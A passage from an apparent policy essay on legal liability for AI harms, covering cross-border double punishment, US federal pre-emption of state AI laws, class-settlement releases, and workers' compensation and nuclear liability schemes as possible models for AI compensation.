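AI cases can raise the same problem, since a missing age check can breach data protection, consumer and platform law in several countries. A developer could quickly accept a small fine, let it become final, and try to use it to block a larger one. Regulators can prevent this by agreeing early on who will punish what. The ban on double punishment doesn't stop victims from claiming compensation or regulators from ordering changes. It should not protect OpenAI from an Irish fine over the launch of ChatGPT either, because the Rome court annulled the Italian fine without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

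American law is more permissive. The Constitution's ban on double jeopardy applies to criminal punishment, and civil penalties usually do not count as criminal punishment. The ban also does not stop a state and the federal government from both prosecuting the same conduct.

European regulators may also apply one another's law, within limits. In 2019 Germany's competition authority ordered Facebook to stop combining users' data from different services and websites without their consent. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR in such a case, but must consult the data protection authorities and may not contradict their decisions. The AI Act goes further towards Hacker's model by giving equality bodies and similar authorities access to the documents that providers of high-risk systems must keep. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed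 postponing the duties on those systems, including the duty to keep these documents, to as late as December 2027.

### Federal pre-emption in the United States

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can also write an express override into a statute, as it did for medical devices in 1976. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that Charles Riegel could not bring ordinary state tort claims against the maker of a catheter that burst during his heart surgery, because federal officials had approved the device after a full safety review. A year later the court let a musician who had lost her arm sue the maker of an approved drug, since Congress had not included a similar clause for drugs. Whether an AI licensing law would bar tort claims could therefore depend on whether Congress included such a clause.

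Congress has passed no such clause for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. House Republicans considered another attempt that November, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). By mid-September eleven AI bills had left committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But none of the three main bills of December, including Trahan's revised one, would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), *The strongest AI bills yet*).

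The executive branch has tried to override state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 gave several agencies tasks due by March 11. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group, reports that only the Justice Department met the deadline, by setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In April the department joined a suit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's 2024 statute, arguing that the statute violated equal protection by making firms prevent unintentional disparate impact. That argument does not depend on pre-emption, and no judge ruled on it. The parties agreed to freeze enforcement, and Colorado then replaced the statute. McDermott expects xAI and the department to challenge the replacement too (*Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*).

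The FTC's proposed statement is the closest thing to a pre-emption argument. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objects that the agency cannot displace state laws that Congress has left in place. The agency's case is also weak because the agency itself accepts that truthful disclosure about a model's aims may avoid deception. A firm could then correct for bias, tell its customers, and comply with both federal and state law. A policy statement also does not bind judges.

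Most of the five routes would probably survive a law like the June draft, because negligence and consumer statutes apply to everyone and do not target AI. But a developer could argue that a verdict about how it trained its model regulates development, since the Supreme Court treated ordinary tort duties as state "requirements" in Riegel's case.

### Claims that a settlement gives away

Settlements can also bar claims under other laws. A US class settlement can release every claim arising from the same facts, including claims nobody pleaded, and it binds class members who do not opt out. If Rosa received $75 from a settlement over inaccurate credit files, she could lose the right to sue for her $1,900 in negligence or under housing law. In 1996, the Supreme Court let a settlement in a Delaware court release federal claims that the Delaware court had no power to hear.

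The order in which claims are settled or brought can affect which ones survive. In the RealPage litigation, the private settlement came first, and the states lost their claims on residents' behalf. In the Meta case the states settled first, and injured families kept their claims. Even without a settlement, someone who loses a negligence suit usually cannot sue the same defendant again under another law over the same events, so her lawyer has to plead every available claim at the start. In Canada, claimants have to choose earlier because the Bhadauria ruling keeps most claims based only on discrimination out of court.

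### Workers' compensation and nuclear liability

Legislators have sometimes chosen a single legal route for a particular kind of harm. Before workers' compensation, an injured American factory worker had to prove his employer's negligence, and he could lose because he or a colleague had also been careless. From 1911, states replaced that claim with insured benefits. Nuclear liability statutes followed in the 1950s and 1960s, when private insurers would not cover the worst accidents and suppliers were reluctant to build reactors without protection from liability.

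| | Workers' compensation in US states | Nuclear liability |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The employer's insurance | The operator's insurance; in the US, then a levy on all reactor owners |
| Proof of fault | Not needed | Not needed for a serious accident |
| What victims gave up | Damages for pain and suffering, and negligence suits against the employer | Often any compensation above a cap; in Canada and most of Europe, suits against suppliers |
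| What firms gained | Predictable costs and immunity from most suits | Predictable costs and willing suppliers |

Workers' compensation pays quickly for a broken arm, and most employers' premiums rise when their workers have more accidents. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated around 1990 that American workplace death rates would be as much as a third higher without it. But the economic historian Price Fishback found that deaths in coal mines rose after states introduced it, possibly because miners had less to lose from taking risks and owners could not easily supervise them.

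The scheme has worked less well for slow diseases, because workers must still show what caused their illness even though they need not prove fault. Many workers with asbestos illnesses sued the manufacturers instead. An AI compensation fund could similarly pay people quickly if they lost a flat because of a duplicate record, but if someone died after months of chatbot conversations, it would have to decide whether the chatbot caused the death, as courts are now being asked to do.

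Workers' compensation already covers some AI injuries. A warehouse worker crushed by a robot can collect from the employer's insurer without proving anyone's fault, then sue the robot's manufacturer for losses the insurance doesn't cover. The insurer can usually recover its payments from the manufacturer, so the manufacturer still has an incentive to build a safer robot.

Nuclear law protects suppliers more. Japanese law made the operator, Tepco, solely liable for the 2011 Fukushima disaster, without any cap. Tepco has paid more than ¥10 trillion and needed state support, while a Tokyo court dismissed a suit against General Electric and two other companies that built the reactors. The same rule for AI would make Rosa's landlord pay for harm caused by the screening company's software.

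The American version, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, is a better model. Each site carries $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor contribute, up to roughly $16 billion in total, so each owner can lose money through another's carelessness. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up its own inspection body, whose ratings affect insurance premiums. A similar pool might suit the few companies that test the most capable AI agents, since each is both builder and operator during a test.

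It would not solve the problem of scale, because $16 billion is less than 0.2% of the $10 trillion disaster imagined earlier. Nuclear operators also got their cap along with a licensing system, which bars anyone from running a reactor without federal approval. If AI companies received the cap without the licensing, they would have less to fear from courts and would face no inspections.
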